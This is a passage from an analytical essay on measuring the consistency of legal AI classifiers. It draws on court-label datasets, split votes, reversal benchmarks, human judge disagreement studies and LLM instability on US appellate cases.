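
$$\binom{9}{7} \Big/ \binom{24}{7} = \frac{36}{346{,}104} \approx 0.0001$$

or about one in 9,600. Lautsi is an extreme case, and it appears here because of the reversal, so this figure does not show how often unanimous panels go astray. But it does suggest that the seven votes were not seven independent opinions. Judges on a panel deliberate together and hear the same advocates. The two panels also heard different arguments. One organisation intervened before the Chamber, whereas the European Court of Human Rights' *Lautsi and Others v. Italy* (2011) lists ten governments and 33 members of the European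 Parliament among those who intervened before the Grand Chamber.

### Which answer to store

The makers of a dataset have to decide whether to record Lautsi's case as a violation. The natural choice is the last answer, which the European Court of Human Rights' press release *Crucifixes in Italian State-School Classrooms* (2011) describes as final. However, a final answer is not necessarily correct. Justice Robert Jackson made this point about the US Supreme Court in *Brown v. Allen* (1953), a case about when federal courts may re-examine convictions by state courts. He wrote that "we are infallible only because we are final", and thought that a still higher court, if there were one, would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals.

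On Jackson's view, the Grand Chamber's answer prevails because nobody can appeal against it, and nine votes out of 17 would have had the same effect as fifteen. Finality also matters for labels because later panels normally follow the Grand Chamber, so its ruling becomes part of the law. A model asked in 2012 about a crucifix in another Italian classroom should have answered "no violation". The right answer for a model asked in 2010 is less clear, because the Chamber may have misread the Convention, or the law may have been open until the Grand Chamber settled it. A dataset's makers need not resolve this, but they should store the date, the tier and the votes beside each outcome. Most final labels come from cases that were never reheard, since a Chamber judgment becomes final if nobody asks for a rehearing in time.

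Other researchers use the lowest court's decision as the label. *JurisCTC* (2025), a system for predicting judgments, does this for Chinese civil cases, on the ground that higher courts correct relatively few first-instance outcomes. This is reasonable if the aim is a low overall error rate. If parties appeal 15% of judgments and the appeal courts change 11% of those, fewer than 2% of the labels differ from the final outcome. But those labels will all be for disputed cases, where people most want consistency tests.

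The Lautsi judgments also show how court labels can conflict with a paraphrase test. Both describe the same events in different words, though some details differ. In the 2009 text, Lautsi raises the matter at a school meeting and cites a ruling against crucifixes in polling stations, while in the 2011 text her husband raises it. According to the 2009 text, a ministerial directive "recommended" crucifixes, but in the 2011 text the minister instructed officials to ensure that they were there. The 2009 text dates this directive to October 2007, after the Italian proceedings had ended, which must be a slip for 2002. The two texts also give different months for the Consiglio di Stato's judgment.

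A dataset that contains both texts labels the first "violation" and the second "no violation". A classifier that reproduces both labels is scored as fully accurate but fails the paraphrase test, while one that gives the same answer twice passes the test but is marked wrong on one text. If the two texts are a valid pair, one of the labels must be wrong. Anyone who wants to keep both labels has to name a fact or a rule that changed between the texts. Who spoke at the school meeting surely can't matter, but a lawyer might argue that the difference between recommending and instructing does.

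### Votes as labels

In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) added the judges' votes to a dataset of about 11,000 Strasbourg cases. An applicant often alleges violations of several articles of the Convention, and the judges vote on each, so the researchers counted each alleged article in a case separately. About 7% of the resulting 17,604 case-article pairs had split votes. A single judge dissented in about 60% of the split Chamber votes.

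The 7% probably understates how often Strasbourg judges disagree. Committees can't deliver a split judgment, so any committee cases in the data are unanimous by rule. But a lone dissent may be weak evidence that a case was hard. The judge elected for the accused state sits on the panel, and earlier research found that these national judges dissent more often than their colleagues when the court finds a violation.

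Xu and colleagues then trained a classifier built on Legal-BERT, the language model Fluri's team also used, and tested it on more recent cases. They measured its performance by F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the real violations and raises few false alarms. It scored 69.3 on pairs with unanimous votes and 53.7 on pairs with split votes. The test included only 112 split pairs, and the score on them varied by several points between training runs, but the gap is too large for that variation to explain. Some of the gap could still come from a difference in how common violations are in the two groups, which affects F1.

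So the cases that divided the judges were also harder for the classifier. Within the split cases, however, the classifier's difficulty was almost unrelated to how evenly the judges had divided (a correlation of −0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Its probabilities were also far from the share of judges who found a violation. If six of seven judges find a violation, that share is 86%, and a probability of 60% is 26 points away. The average distance on split cases was 41 points. A program that always answered 50% would have done better, because it would never be more than 36 points away on a split Chamber vote.

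Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Training on the vote shares instead of the outcomes alone reduced the average distance on split cases only from 41.0 to 40.7 points, and the F1 score on those cases fell to 46.2. Pulling all the probabilities towards the middle reduced the distance on split cases to 28.3 points but increased it on unanimous cases from 25.1 to 37.2. The researchers rightly do not call this an improvement.

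It is not obvious that a model's probability should match the vote share, because a six-to-one vote does not mean the majority has an 86% chance of being right. In Lautsi, the share of judges who found a violation went from 100% to 12%, although the Convention's wording had not changed. A good lawyer might also be almost certain that a particular dissenter was mistaken. Vote shares seem more useful for sorting cases. A split vote shows that competent judges disagreed, so a tester can report flips on those cases separately and be slower to call them errors. A unanimous vote suggests, but does not prove, that other judges would have agreed.

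The judges' disagreements are partly political. Xu and colleagues found slightly more disagreement when the accused state was a strong democracy. They report the same for vulnerable applicants, but that result is doubtful because the printed p-value of 0.006 does not match the printed t-value of 1.89, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06. They expected more disagreement in the cases that the court selects as most significant, but found slightly less.

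Some labels are wrong because the database misrecords what the court decided, so it is worth checking the records before debating whether the judges were right. The researchers found that the records of which articles the court had found violated were inconsistent for about 2% of the training pairs. They corrected these along with the more numerous errors in the lists of alleged articles. When they trained the classifier on the corrected data, its score on the full test set rose from 63.9 to 68.0, although part of the rise may be chance.

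### Which facts matter, and who wrote them

A court label applies to a whole case, but a paraphrase test usually changes particular facts, so the tester wants to know which facts the outcome depends on. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two specialists in human rights law, one of them a former case lawyer at the court, to read the facts of 40 cases. The specialists predicted the outcome for each article allegedly violated and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. This produced 76 case-article pairs.

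The researchers measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average was 0.24, and no pair scored above 0.56. Part of the disagreement came from the task, because the specialists knew which article the applicant had invoked but not which part of it. Article 6, on fair trials, covers many separate rights, and agreement on it averaged only 0.15.

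Surprisingly, the specialists agreed more about the relevant facts when they predicted different outcomes (0.34) than when they predicted the same one (0.23). They apparently picked out the same passages but drew opposite conclusions. It is also surprising that they agreed more on cases that had split the judges. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law on those points had settled by the time the specialists read the cases. If so, a hard case can become easier over time, and the votes show only how hard it was when the judges decided it.

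Testers cannot validate a paraphrase by checking only "the facts that matter", because two specialists would check different passages. The classifiers in this study agreed with the specialists even less than the specialists agreed with each other. Agreement between the words that most influenced a classifier and the words a specialist highlighted was around 0.1. When Fluri and colleagues reworded the fact their classifier weighted most, they may well have reworded something a lawyer would have skipped.

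The facts are not neutral either. The court's registry, the lawyers who prepare its cases, drafts them from what the two sides submitted. The two specialists were warned in their instructions that the facts are not objective and have been "trimmed by the Registry". A published judgment also contains both the facts and the decision. A drafter who knows that the court will find a violation may, without meaning to, give three paragraphs to the delays in an investigation and one line to the government's explanation.

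The drafter's emphasis affects a paraphrase test in two ways. A classifier may give the same answer to every rewording because they all preserve that emphasis, in which case it is consistently following the drafter's view of the case. Or a rewording may remove a telling phrase and flip the classifier's answer, showing that it relied on hints that an undecided case would not contain. A tester could reduce the problem by using the statement of facts that the court publishes when it notifies a government of a case, before any judge has ruled on the merits.

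Another option is to remove hints about the outcome. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about rules, includes 242 decisions by a US immigration appeals office. The analysis in these decisions strongly indicates the result, so the dataset includes facts-only narratives written by a language model. But a model has then already reworded each case before any paraphrase test begins, and it may have dropped or changed a legally important word.

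### Reversed judgments as error labels

Perhaps a higher court's correction can serve as a label for a lower court's error. Researchers in China have built several datasets on this idea, using judgments that Chinese courts publish online.

*AppealCase* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) matches 10,000 civil judgments with the decisions on appeal, using cases chosen so that half were reversals. Its program marks a judgment as reversed unless the appeal decision contains both "appeal dismissed" and "original judgment upheld", so a judgment corrected only on the interest due would probably count as reversed. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 7,351 such pairs and counts a case as reversed if the appeal court changed the judgment or sent it back for retrial. *DeonticBench* likewise treats an immigration case sent back to the original office as a success for the applicant, although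 the office may refuse the application again.

An appeal court can rightly reverse a judgment that was correct on the evidence the first judge had. In 4,519 of Huang's cases, a party submitted new information during the appeal. Suppose the trial judge orders Dana to pay for Lee's carpet, and on appeal Dana produces a message in which Lee agreed to the later finishing date. If the appeal court reverses because of that message, a model that saw only the first file and endorsed the first judgment would be counted as having missed an error.

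Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AR-BENCH*, avoid this difficulty by making the errors themselves. They took real criminal judgments and altered some in six ways. They substituted a similar but wrong charge, left out a charge, moved a prison term outside the legal range, ignored a circumstance that should have affected the sentence, or set a fine outside a fixed or a proportional limit. No appeal court found these errors, although the benchmark is named after appellate review. Its instructions to models define an error as an explicit conflict with the facts or the law, and exclude reasonable differences over sentencing.

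| Source | What counts as an error | Best result among the models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Any appeal outcome other than dismissal with the judgment upheld | F1 of 44.6 at predicting reversal and its reasons; 57.4 in cases with new information |
| Yang and colleagues | The appeal court changes the judgment or orders a retrial | 67.2% accuracy, with half the test cases reversed |
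| Li and colleagues | An error that the researchers inserted | 92.3% accuracy at detecting errors; 74.1% at correcting them |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. The scores are less informative than the contrast between the rows, which shows that models found artificial errors far more easily than they predicted real reversals. The artificial errors are often crude. For example, to create an ignored mitigating circumstance, Li's team raised the sentence to at least 90% of the maximum and deleted the passage that discussed the circumstance. Real appeals depend on disputed evidence and arguable readings of a contract.

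Yang's 67.2% would also look worse in practice. In their full dataset, the appeal courts reversed 10.7% of the judgments. If a model recognises 67% of both reversed and upheld judgments, then of 1,000 appealed judgments it correctly flags about 72 as reversed and wrongly flags about 295. Only about one in five flagged judgments would be a real reversal.

Li and colleagues also compared people with Qwen3-Max, one of the strongest models in their test, on 150 samples. People were much better at correcting errors, with an F1 score of 70.1 against the model's 53.8. At detecting errors, people scored 49.5 and the model 48.5, which is oddly low given the accuracies above 90%. Each detection score averages the scores for sound and faulty judgments, so it would fall just under 50 if the sample contained only faulty judgments and the reader flagged nearly all of them. If that is what happened, people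 caught about 98% of the errors and the model about 94%, and the comparison doesn't show how often either would wrongly flag a sound judgment.

Inserted errors are useful for consistency tests because the tester knows how the original and altered judgments are related, at least where the alteration breaks a legal limit, and a model that approves both has made a mistake. This assumes that the original is sound. In one published example, the supposedly correct judgment convicts a man of contract fraud under Article 244 of China's Criminal Law, which concerns forced labour. Contract fraud is Article 224. The court may have made the error, or someone may have introduced it when copying or translating the judgment, but a model would be justified in reporting it either way.

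### Reversal rates and error rates

Reversal rates vary widely depending on how cases reach the court or the dataset. Yang and colleagues cite an official rate of 10% to 11% for Chinese appeals from 2021 to 2023. Appeal courts had reversed 98 of the 416 test cases (24%) in *FAIR* (2023), which studied disputes over whether people past retirement age count as employees. France's Court of Cassation, which reviews only points of law, rejected 67.5% of civil appeals between 2016 and 2025, according to *A Grammar of French Civil Cassation* (2026), so it quashed at most about a third of the decisions before it. The US Supreme Court chooses nearly all of its cases and usually reverses well over half of the decisions it reviews.

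Reversal rates depend partly on which cases a court hears, so they don't show that American judges err five times as often as Chinese ones. The justices of the US Supreme Court tend to take cases where they suspect a mistake or where lower courts disagree. French litigants can appeal on a point of law without first persuading the court that the point is important. Even when a decision is quashed, its result may have been right, because the court that rehears the case may reach the same outcome for better reasons.

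The larger gap is in the cases that nobody appealed. Let $a$ be the share of judgments that someone appeals, $r$ the share of those that the appeal court reverses, and $u$ the unknown share of wrong judgments among the rest. If the appeal court is always right, then

$$\text{error rate} = a\,r + (1-a)\,u$$

With $a = 15\%$ and $r = 10.7\%$, the first term is 1.6%. But $u$ could in principle be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 86.6%. We can narrow this range with common sense, but not with the appeal records.

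It is hard to guess whether $u$ is higher or lower than $r$. Lawyers advise against hopeless appeals, so most unappealed judgments should be sound. But an appeal over a ruined carpet can cost more than the carpet, so Lee may accept a wrong judgment that a company would have appealed. Some parties also settle after the judgment. Yang's team excluded appeals that ended in mediation or withdrawal because these rarely produce a reasoned judgment, but some may have ended that way because the first judgment was plainly wrong.

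A dataset that labels every unappealed judgment as correct will therefore contain an unknown number of errors. A dataset built only from appeals will contain unusually many disputed cases, so a flip rate measured on it does not apply to a court's ordinary work, where fewer cases are close. Estimating $u$ would require other judges to decide a random sample of unappealed cases afresh.

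## The same files given to different judges

In the spring of 1974, Partridge and Eldridge gave fifty federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont the same files to find out how far a sentence depended on who imposed it. They ran the experiment for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, and describe it in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974). The judges received five files a week for six weeks. Each file was a presentence report, in which a probation officer sets out the crime and the offender's history. The first twenty came from real cases with the names and dates changed, and no judge received a defendant he or she had already sentenced.

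One file described a union official over 40, convicted at trial of extortionate lending and tax offences. He had three earlier convictions. The most lenient judge gave him three years in prison and no fine, while the harshest gave him twenty years and a fine of $65,000. Other judges also differed widely. Of the 45 whose sentences could be ranked, twelve imposed fifteen years or more and another twelve imposed eight years and $20,000 or less. Parole would have narrowed the gap, since the official could have applied for it after one year under the lightest sentence and after six years and eight months under the heaviest.

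In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges did not even agree on whether to send the defendant to prison. Another file concerned a man with a white-collar job, on methadone treatment for heroin addiction, who had pleaded guilty to possessing barbiturates with intent to distribute them. Thirty-five judges sent him to prison and seven gave him probation. If we draw two of those 42 judges at random, the chance that they disagree about prison is

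$$\frac{35 \times 7}{\binom{42}{2}} = \frac{245}{861} \approx 28\%$$

Hardly any judge was consistently harsh or lenient, so a few judges of each kind don't explain the disagreement. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges' sentences in each of thirteen cases from most to least severe. Of the 29 judges whose average rank was near the middle, 26 were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another. The 32 judges with more than five years on the federal bench disagreed about as widely as the others.

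No real person went to prison in the experiment, and Partridge and Eldridge accept that the judges probably took less care than usual. A few of the sentences were unlawful. But the spread of sentences was much the same when they looked only at experienced judges sentencing for familiar offences. The experiment also removed one source of disagreement, because in real life different probation officers would have written up similar cases differently. They concluded that the spread reasonably approximated what happened in court. One exception was the Eastern District of New York, where judges normally consulted two colleagues before passing sentence.

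### Asylum cases assigned by chance

US asylum cases provide evidence from decisions with real consequences. Many immigration courts assign applications to judges at random, so judges in the same court should receive a similar mix of cases. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. A Colombian applicant in Miami had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building.

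Such gaps persisted in the six years to September 2024, when one San Francisco judge denied 1.3% of asylum claims and another denied 91.6%, according to figures from the research project TRAC in Punjab Outlook's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*. These figures are cruder than the Miami ones because they don't compare applicants of one nationality, and TRAC warns that differences in caseload also affect denial rates.

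Individual judges' denial rates also change over time. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) follows 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three quarters of them denied a larger share of claims in 2026 than in 2021. Because policy and caseloads changed over the same period, we can't tell how many of the judges would have decided the same file differently.

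### What disagreement can reveal about error

Unlike the sentencing study, the asylum data never show two judges deciding the same case. They show only how often each judge says yes. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, worked out what such rates can and cannot establish. Two judges who each grant half of their cases might grant the same half, or they might disagree about every case. If one judge would say yes in a share $p$ of the cases and the other in a share $q$, the share $d$ on which they would disagree satisfies

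$$|p - q| \;\leq\; d \;\leq\; \min(p + q,\; 2 - p - q)$$

We can compare these limits with actual disagreement at the US Supreme Court, where the justices vote on the same cases. In the 2000 to 2009 terms, Clarence Thomas voted for the liberal side 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Those rates alone are consistent with disagreement in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. The two justices actually disagreed in 41%.

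The lower limit assumes that the stricter judge says no whenever the more generous judge does. The constantly changing ranks in the sentencing study suggest that this is rarely true, at least across different kinds of crime. Differences in rates will therefore often understate how much judges disagree.

To get from disagreement to error, Fischman imagines a court of seven judges who say yes in 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of cases. Suppose every case has one right answer, and the right answer is yes in a share $t$ of them. A judge who says yes in a share $p_i$ must then be wrong in at least $|p_i - t|$ of the cases. The average of these gaps is smallest when $t$ equals the middle judge's rate, 30%, so

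$$\text{average error rate} \;\geq\; \frac{20 + 10 + 5 + 0 + 5 + 20 + 30}{7}\,\% \;\approx\; 12.9\%$$

The reasoning is similar to that behind the $f/2$ bound for flips, since two people who disagree about a question with one right answer can't both be right.

Suppose instead that none of the seven judges makes mistakes. The 10% judge and the 60% judge give different answers in at least half of the cases, so the law must permit either answer in those cases. It could also be that some of the disagreements are errors and the rest are cases where the law permits either answer. We can't determine the right split from the rates alone, because it depends on one's view of the law.

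Fischman applied this to claims by Chinese applicants in New York's immigration court in 2003, where judges' grant rates ranged from 2% to 89%. In a working draft of the article, he estimated that two randomly chosen judges would disagree on between 29% and 52% of the claims. If each claim had one right answer, the judges got at least a fifth of them wrong. They could have made no errors only if at least 84% of the claims could lawfully have gone either way. That share seems hard to accept, even under a refugee test as vague as a "well-founded fear of persecution".

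These are minimum error rates, and the true ones could be far higher. In another of Fischman's examples, two judges decide every case wrongly in the same way. When a third judge joins them and decides every case correctly, disagreement rises from zero even though the court has improved.

Recent asylum figures illustrate how agreement between judges can rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. For a given grant rate $g$, disagreement is greatest when every claim would succeed before the same share of judges, and two random judges then differ with probability $2g(1-g)$. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (TRAC, 2025) reports that judges granted 38.2% of claims in August 2024, so two random judges would disagree on at most about 47% of claims. By June 2026 judges granted 5.5%, and the maximum was about 10%. Judges who reject almost every claim will mostly agree, whether or not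 the rejections are correct.

### How often one judge changes

Disagreement between judges is the best-documented human baseline, but it doesn't correspond to a model's flip between paraphrases. There are three separate quantities here.

| What changes | What it measures in judges | The equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | Disagreement between judges | Two models answer the same text differently |
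| Only the occasion | One judge's inconsistency on the same file | Run-to-run noise |
| The wording | One judge's response to a reworded file | A flip in a paraphrase test |

Partridge and Eldridge deliberately left out the effects of a judge's mood and prejudices, and no judge in their experiment sentenced the same file twice. The changing ranks could therefore mean that each judge followed consistent but complicated principles, a possibility Partridge and Eldridge defend, or that some judges would have sentenced the same file differently a week later.

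*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate a judge's own inconsistency from disagreement with colleagues, using 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates decide whether to release people on a promise to return or to require money first. The researchers matched each sampled case with a similar case before the same magistrate and a similar case before a different one. Paired cases got the same result 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both, and about 55% of the time when different magistrates did.

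The matched cases were only similar, and court data can make very different cases look alike, so the first figure doesn't show that magistrates contradict themselves in a quarter of cases. Manchanda and colleagues describe two family assaults with similar recorded features. The magistrate released the man who had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle, and required money from the man who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby. Treating these two cases differently is not inconsistent. This example comes from cases that the researchers removed before matching, but the matched cases may also differ in ways that the data don't record.

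The removal itself probably pushed the figure the other way. Manchanda and colleagues removed about 18% of all cases because no simple decision rule could predict their outcomes. They read 100 of these and attributed the outcomes to form errors, charges in other places and details missing from the data. If any of the other removed cases reflected a magistrate's inconsistency, removing them hid it.

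The 55% agreement rate is also surprisingly low. Magistrates refused release without payment in 82.5% of cases across the full dataset. Two magistrates who ignored the files and refused at random at that rate would agree $0.825^2 + 0.175^2 \approx 71\%$ of the time. Releases must therefore have carried more weight in the comparisons than in the full dataset, perhaps because every pair of magistrates counted equally, however few cases they had decided. The gap between 76% and 55% is better evidence than either number alone, and it suggests that magistrates have stable habits that differ from their colleagues'.

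*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) found a similar pattern in French child custody rulings. Programs trained on one judge's past decisions predicted that judge's rulings better than a program trained on many judges' decisions, despite having far fewer examples.

### How judges respond to a changed file

Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich ran the best-known experiments on how presentation affects judges. In one, some American magistrate judges considered a settlement from the plaintiff's side, where it meant a certain gain, and others from the defendant's side, where it meant a certain loss. The judges who saw a gain were more likely to recommend settling. This shows that framing can influence judges, but each judge saw only one version, so nobody observed an individual judge changing their recommendation when the framing changed.

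Fischman's limits apply here too. If 60% of the judges given one version say yes and 45% of those given the other do, the share of judges who would have answered differently had they read the other version could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. The settlement versions are also not strict paraphrases of each other, because advice to a plaintiff and advice to a defendant could reasonably differ.

The last ten files in the 1974 study came closer to a counterfactual test. Partridge and Eldridge prepared two versions of each file, differing in one respect, and gave each version to a random half of the judges. In one case, the defendant's earlier arrests had led to convictions in one version and mostly to dismissals in the other. Of the 23 ranked sentences for the man with convictions, nine were harsher than every sentence for the man without them. This supports the direction of the effect that Fluri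 and colleagues assumed in their bail test, which was that a worse record should never help the defendant.

Comparing two halves of a group this small can detect only very large effects, because the sentences had to differ by about 40 percentage points at some level of severity before chance became an unlikely explanation. In one case, the defendant pleaded guilty in one version and went to trial in the other, and the sentences did not differ significantly. In another case, a jury had convicted a doctor, and Partridge and Eldridge asked each judge what the sentence would have been if the doctor had pleaded guilty. Nineteen said they would have lowered it, including seven who would have imposed no prison time. Twenty-four would have kept it the same, and none would have raised it.

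When judges compared the two versions directly, none of their answers went in the wrong direction. But seeing both versions together makes it easy to be consistent, just as a model may give matching answers when both questions appear in one session.

The researchers asked the judges how heroin addiction would affect the sentence in a drug-dealing case. Fifteen would have kept the sentence the same, five would have reduced it and one would have increased it. Another twelve would have committed the defendant for observation before deciding. A tester who assumed that addiction should only ever lower a sentence, or only ever raise it, would have counted some of these judges as mistaken.

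None of these experiments had judges read the same facts in two wordings on separate occasions, which a human baseline for a paraphrase test requires. The judges would also have to read some files twice in identical words, so that the researchers could subtract ordinary inconsistency, as Bellibatlu and colleagues do for models. Fifty judges took part in the 1974 experiment and 61 in a later one on which state's law governs a traffic accident, so Zambrano is too pessimistic in saying that giving judges identical files has proven impractical. One reason Zambrano gives is that judges take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent. Memory may be the bigger obstacle, since a judge could recognise a file from last month, whereas a model in a new session usually has no record of it.

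### Do inconsistent judges excuse an inconsistent model?

Suppose a model changes its decision on 4% of valid paraphrase pairs. Two of the 1974 judges, picked at random, would have disagreed 28% of the time about whether to imprison the man with the barbiturates. Someone could fairly ask why a court should reject the model for a fault that looks so much smaller than the judges' own.

A defendant who is assigned a judge at random already faces an arbitrary risk, and a model at least as accurate as the judges could reduce it. Courts can also check a model in ways they can't check a judge, such as by submitting ten wordings of every case and sending a case to a person when the model's answers differ. Manchanda and colleagues add that algorithms treat identical cases identically, which is true of a fixed scoring formula but not of a language model whose output varies between runs.

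However, the 28% measures disagreement between judges, so it is not comparable with the 4%. Even if each of the 42 judges had given the same answer to every rewording of the barbiturates file, they could still have disagreed with each other 28% of the time. Replacing them all with one model would remove that disagreement by definition, even if the model were wrong more often than they were. The fair comparison is with how often a single judge changes their answer between paraphrases, which the experiments above did not measure.

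Using human disagreement as a standard also misreads its history, because disagreement between judges was treated as a problem. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recall that Robert Jackson, then Attorney General, told Congress in 1940 that it was "obviously repugnant to one's sense of justice" for a judgment to depend largely on which judge heard the case. The judges of the Second Circuit ran their experiment because many people regarded disparity as a serious evil, and Fischman notes that studies of such disparities helped bring about the federal sentencing guidelines. If courts should reduce disagreement between judges, that disagreement can't also justify new sources of arbitrariness.

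One model may also decide thousands of cases. A 4% flip rate affects the same expected share of people whether one model or fifty judges decide, but a single model's mistakes are likely to be alike. If one of the 21 Texas magistrates is wrong about how to treat young defendants, the others may decide such cases correctly, and the contrast may alert somebody to the problem. The same error in a single model would harm every young defendant, with no differing decisions to reveal it. But engineers who find the fault can correct it for everyone at once, which no appeal court can do with fifty judges.

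The most serious difference is that an interested party can search for a model's flips. A lawyer gets one hearing before a judge and can't rehearse the same case in front of her fifty times. With access to the court's model, the lawyer could try fifty honest descriptions of the facts and file the one that wins. If each had an independent 4% chance of flipping the decision, the chance of finding at least one that worked would be

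$$1 - 0.96^{50} \approx 87\%$$

In practice the chances are not independent, because flips cluster in close cases. The search would therefore succeed more often than this in close cases and less often in clear ones. A skilled searcher could also do better than trying descriptions at random, as Fluri and colleagues did when they reworded the fact their classifier weighted most. An average flip rate on random paraphrases is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave once the parties tailor their writing to it. Before relying on a model, a court would need to measure how often a determined search succeeds. It could make the search harder by having its own staff write the statement of facts.

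## Five hundred split decisions of US appeals courts

Researchers can give a language model the same case as often as they like. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 legal disputes, submitting each one 20 times in exactly the same words.

The disputes came from the US federal Courts of Appeals, which sit one level below the Supreme Court and usually hear cases in panels of three. The researchers chose decisions with one dissent, because these typically involve a hard question and include two well-written, opposing opinions. They left out very short decisions, which tend to be about procedure, and very long ones. They also left out disputes under state law, which varies from state to state.

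OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It changed the names because the published opinions were almost certainly in the models' training data. It was instructed to make both sides equally strong and not to hint at who had won. Each question ended by asking which party should prevail.

One question concerned a Colorado law that denied certain criminal records to anyone who meant to use them to solicit business. Two lawyers and the director of a recovery programme had used the records to write to people facing alcohol and traffic charges, and they argued that the law violated their freedom of speech. Over 20 runs each, GPT-4o split 12 to 8, Claude 3.5 split 11 to 9, and Gemini 1.5 split 10 to 10.

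| Model | Questions that got both answers in 20 runs | How often two runs disagree (implied range) | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 1.1% to 5.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 4.3% to 22.6% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 5.0% to 26.5% | 46.4% |

The first column of results shows the percentage of questions on which each model was unstable. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme call a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differs from the rest. These percentages are not flip rates, because two runs picked at random on an unstable question disagree only 10% of the time when the answers split 19 to 1, and about 53% of the time when they split 10 to 10. The ranges in the table are calculated from these two extremes. Twenty runs also may not reveal all instability. A model that gives its less common answer 1% of the time has an 82% chance of appearing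 stable.

The answers varied even though the researchers had set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero. The researchers aren't certain why. One possible cause is that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and another is that the companies spread requests over different machines. OpenAI's o1, whose temperature users cannot lower, gave both answers to 14 of 50 sampled questions.

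All three models were unstable on only 24 questions, compared with the 11 or 12 expected by chance if their instability were unrelated. So instability reflects the model more than the difficulty of the case, at least among cases that divided a court.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed with the courts slightly more often than chance, and Gemini 1.5 less often. But they calculated their margin of error, about one percentage point, as if all 10,000 answers were independent, when there were only 500 questions. Allowing for this, the margin is closer to four points, so none of the three models' agreement rates clearly differs from chance. Claude 3.5's answers were far more stable than GPT-4o's but matched the courts no more often.

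The models agreed with each other much more often, between 70% and 79% of the time. One explanation the researchers offer is that the summaries make one side look stronger on some questions, whereas the judges had the full record. If so, the court's decision may be the wrong label for a summary even where the court decided the case correctly.

### Subtracting the noise

This experiment measures how much answers vary when the text stays the same, which a paraphrase test has to subtract from its results. It isn't a paraphrase test itself, because it reworded nothing. No lawyer needs to check that the paired texts are equivalent, because they are identical.

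Suppose two runs of GPT-4o on the same text disagree on 15% of the questions, which is within the range in the table. A tester who rewords all 500 questions and submits each version once will see about 75 flips even if the wording has no effect. To find the effect of the wording, the tester must also submit each question twice without changing it. If the reworded pairs produce 95 flips and the identical pairs produce 75, rewording has added about 20 flips, or 4% of the questions, but the tester can't tell which 20 of the 95 they are.

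A tester can learn more by running a single case repeatedly. Suppose a model orders Dana to pay for Lee's carpet in 14 of 20 runs under one wording and in 6 of 20 under the other. If those rates are typical, the wording changed how often the model orders payment by 40 percentage points, but the subtraction that Bellibatlu and colleagues use would give only 16, because it squares the change ($0.4^2 = 0.16$). A tester who can do repeated runs should therefore report the change in the rate.

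Chance can still produce a gap this large. If a model is equally likely to give either answer in a case, two sets of 20 runs on identical text will differ by eight or more answers about one time in 60. Among 500 such cases, about eight would wrongly appear sensitive to wording.

Separating the two effects takes many runs. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) compares variation between calls with variation between prompts, using 40 items, 48 prompts, two orders, three temperatures and four repeats, for a total of 46,080 calls per model. For 500 legal disputes, the same design at a single temperature would need 192,000 calls.

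### Do hard cases have one right answer?

A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had decided the same question both ways. According to Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, none of the analysis was unsound, and the model had weighed the arguments or interests differently in each answer. On the Colorado question, for instance, the answer depended on whether the restriction went further than necessary, a standard they call ambiguous. They don't report how many pairs the expert read, and a second expert might have found some of the analysis unsound.

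If both analyses are sound, it is unclear whether either answer is wrong. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, accepts that identical questions should get identical answers, but adds that conflicting answers may be viable when a question allows more than one legal approach. Comparing the models' answers with human lawyers' answers doesn't resolve this, because someone then has to evaluate the lawyers' answers too.

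The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of a single right answer. In *No Right Answer?* (1978), he imagines a law that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The community and the legislators are divided over whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious, and few of the legislators had thought about it. Dworkin argues that the question may well have a right answer even so.

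Dworkin's argument begins with how concepts like "valid contract" determine a judge's duty. A judge must enforce a valid contract, unless there is some other objection, and must refuse to enforce one that isn't valid. A legal system could create a category in between, such as "inchoate" contracts made by teenagers, which judges could enforce or not as they thought best. But lawyers treat "not valid" as the opposite of "valid", and Dworkin sees no evidence that the law contains a hidden third category.

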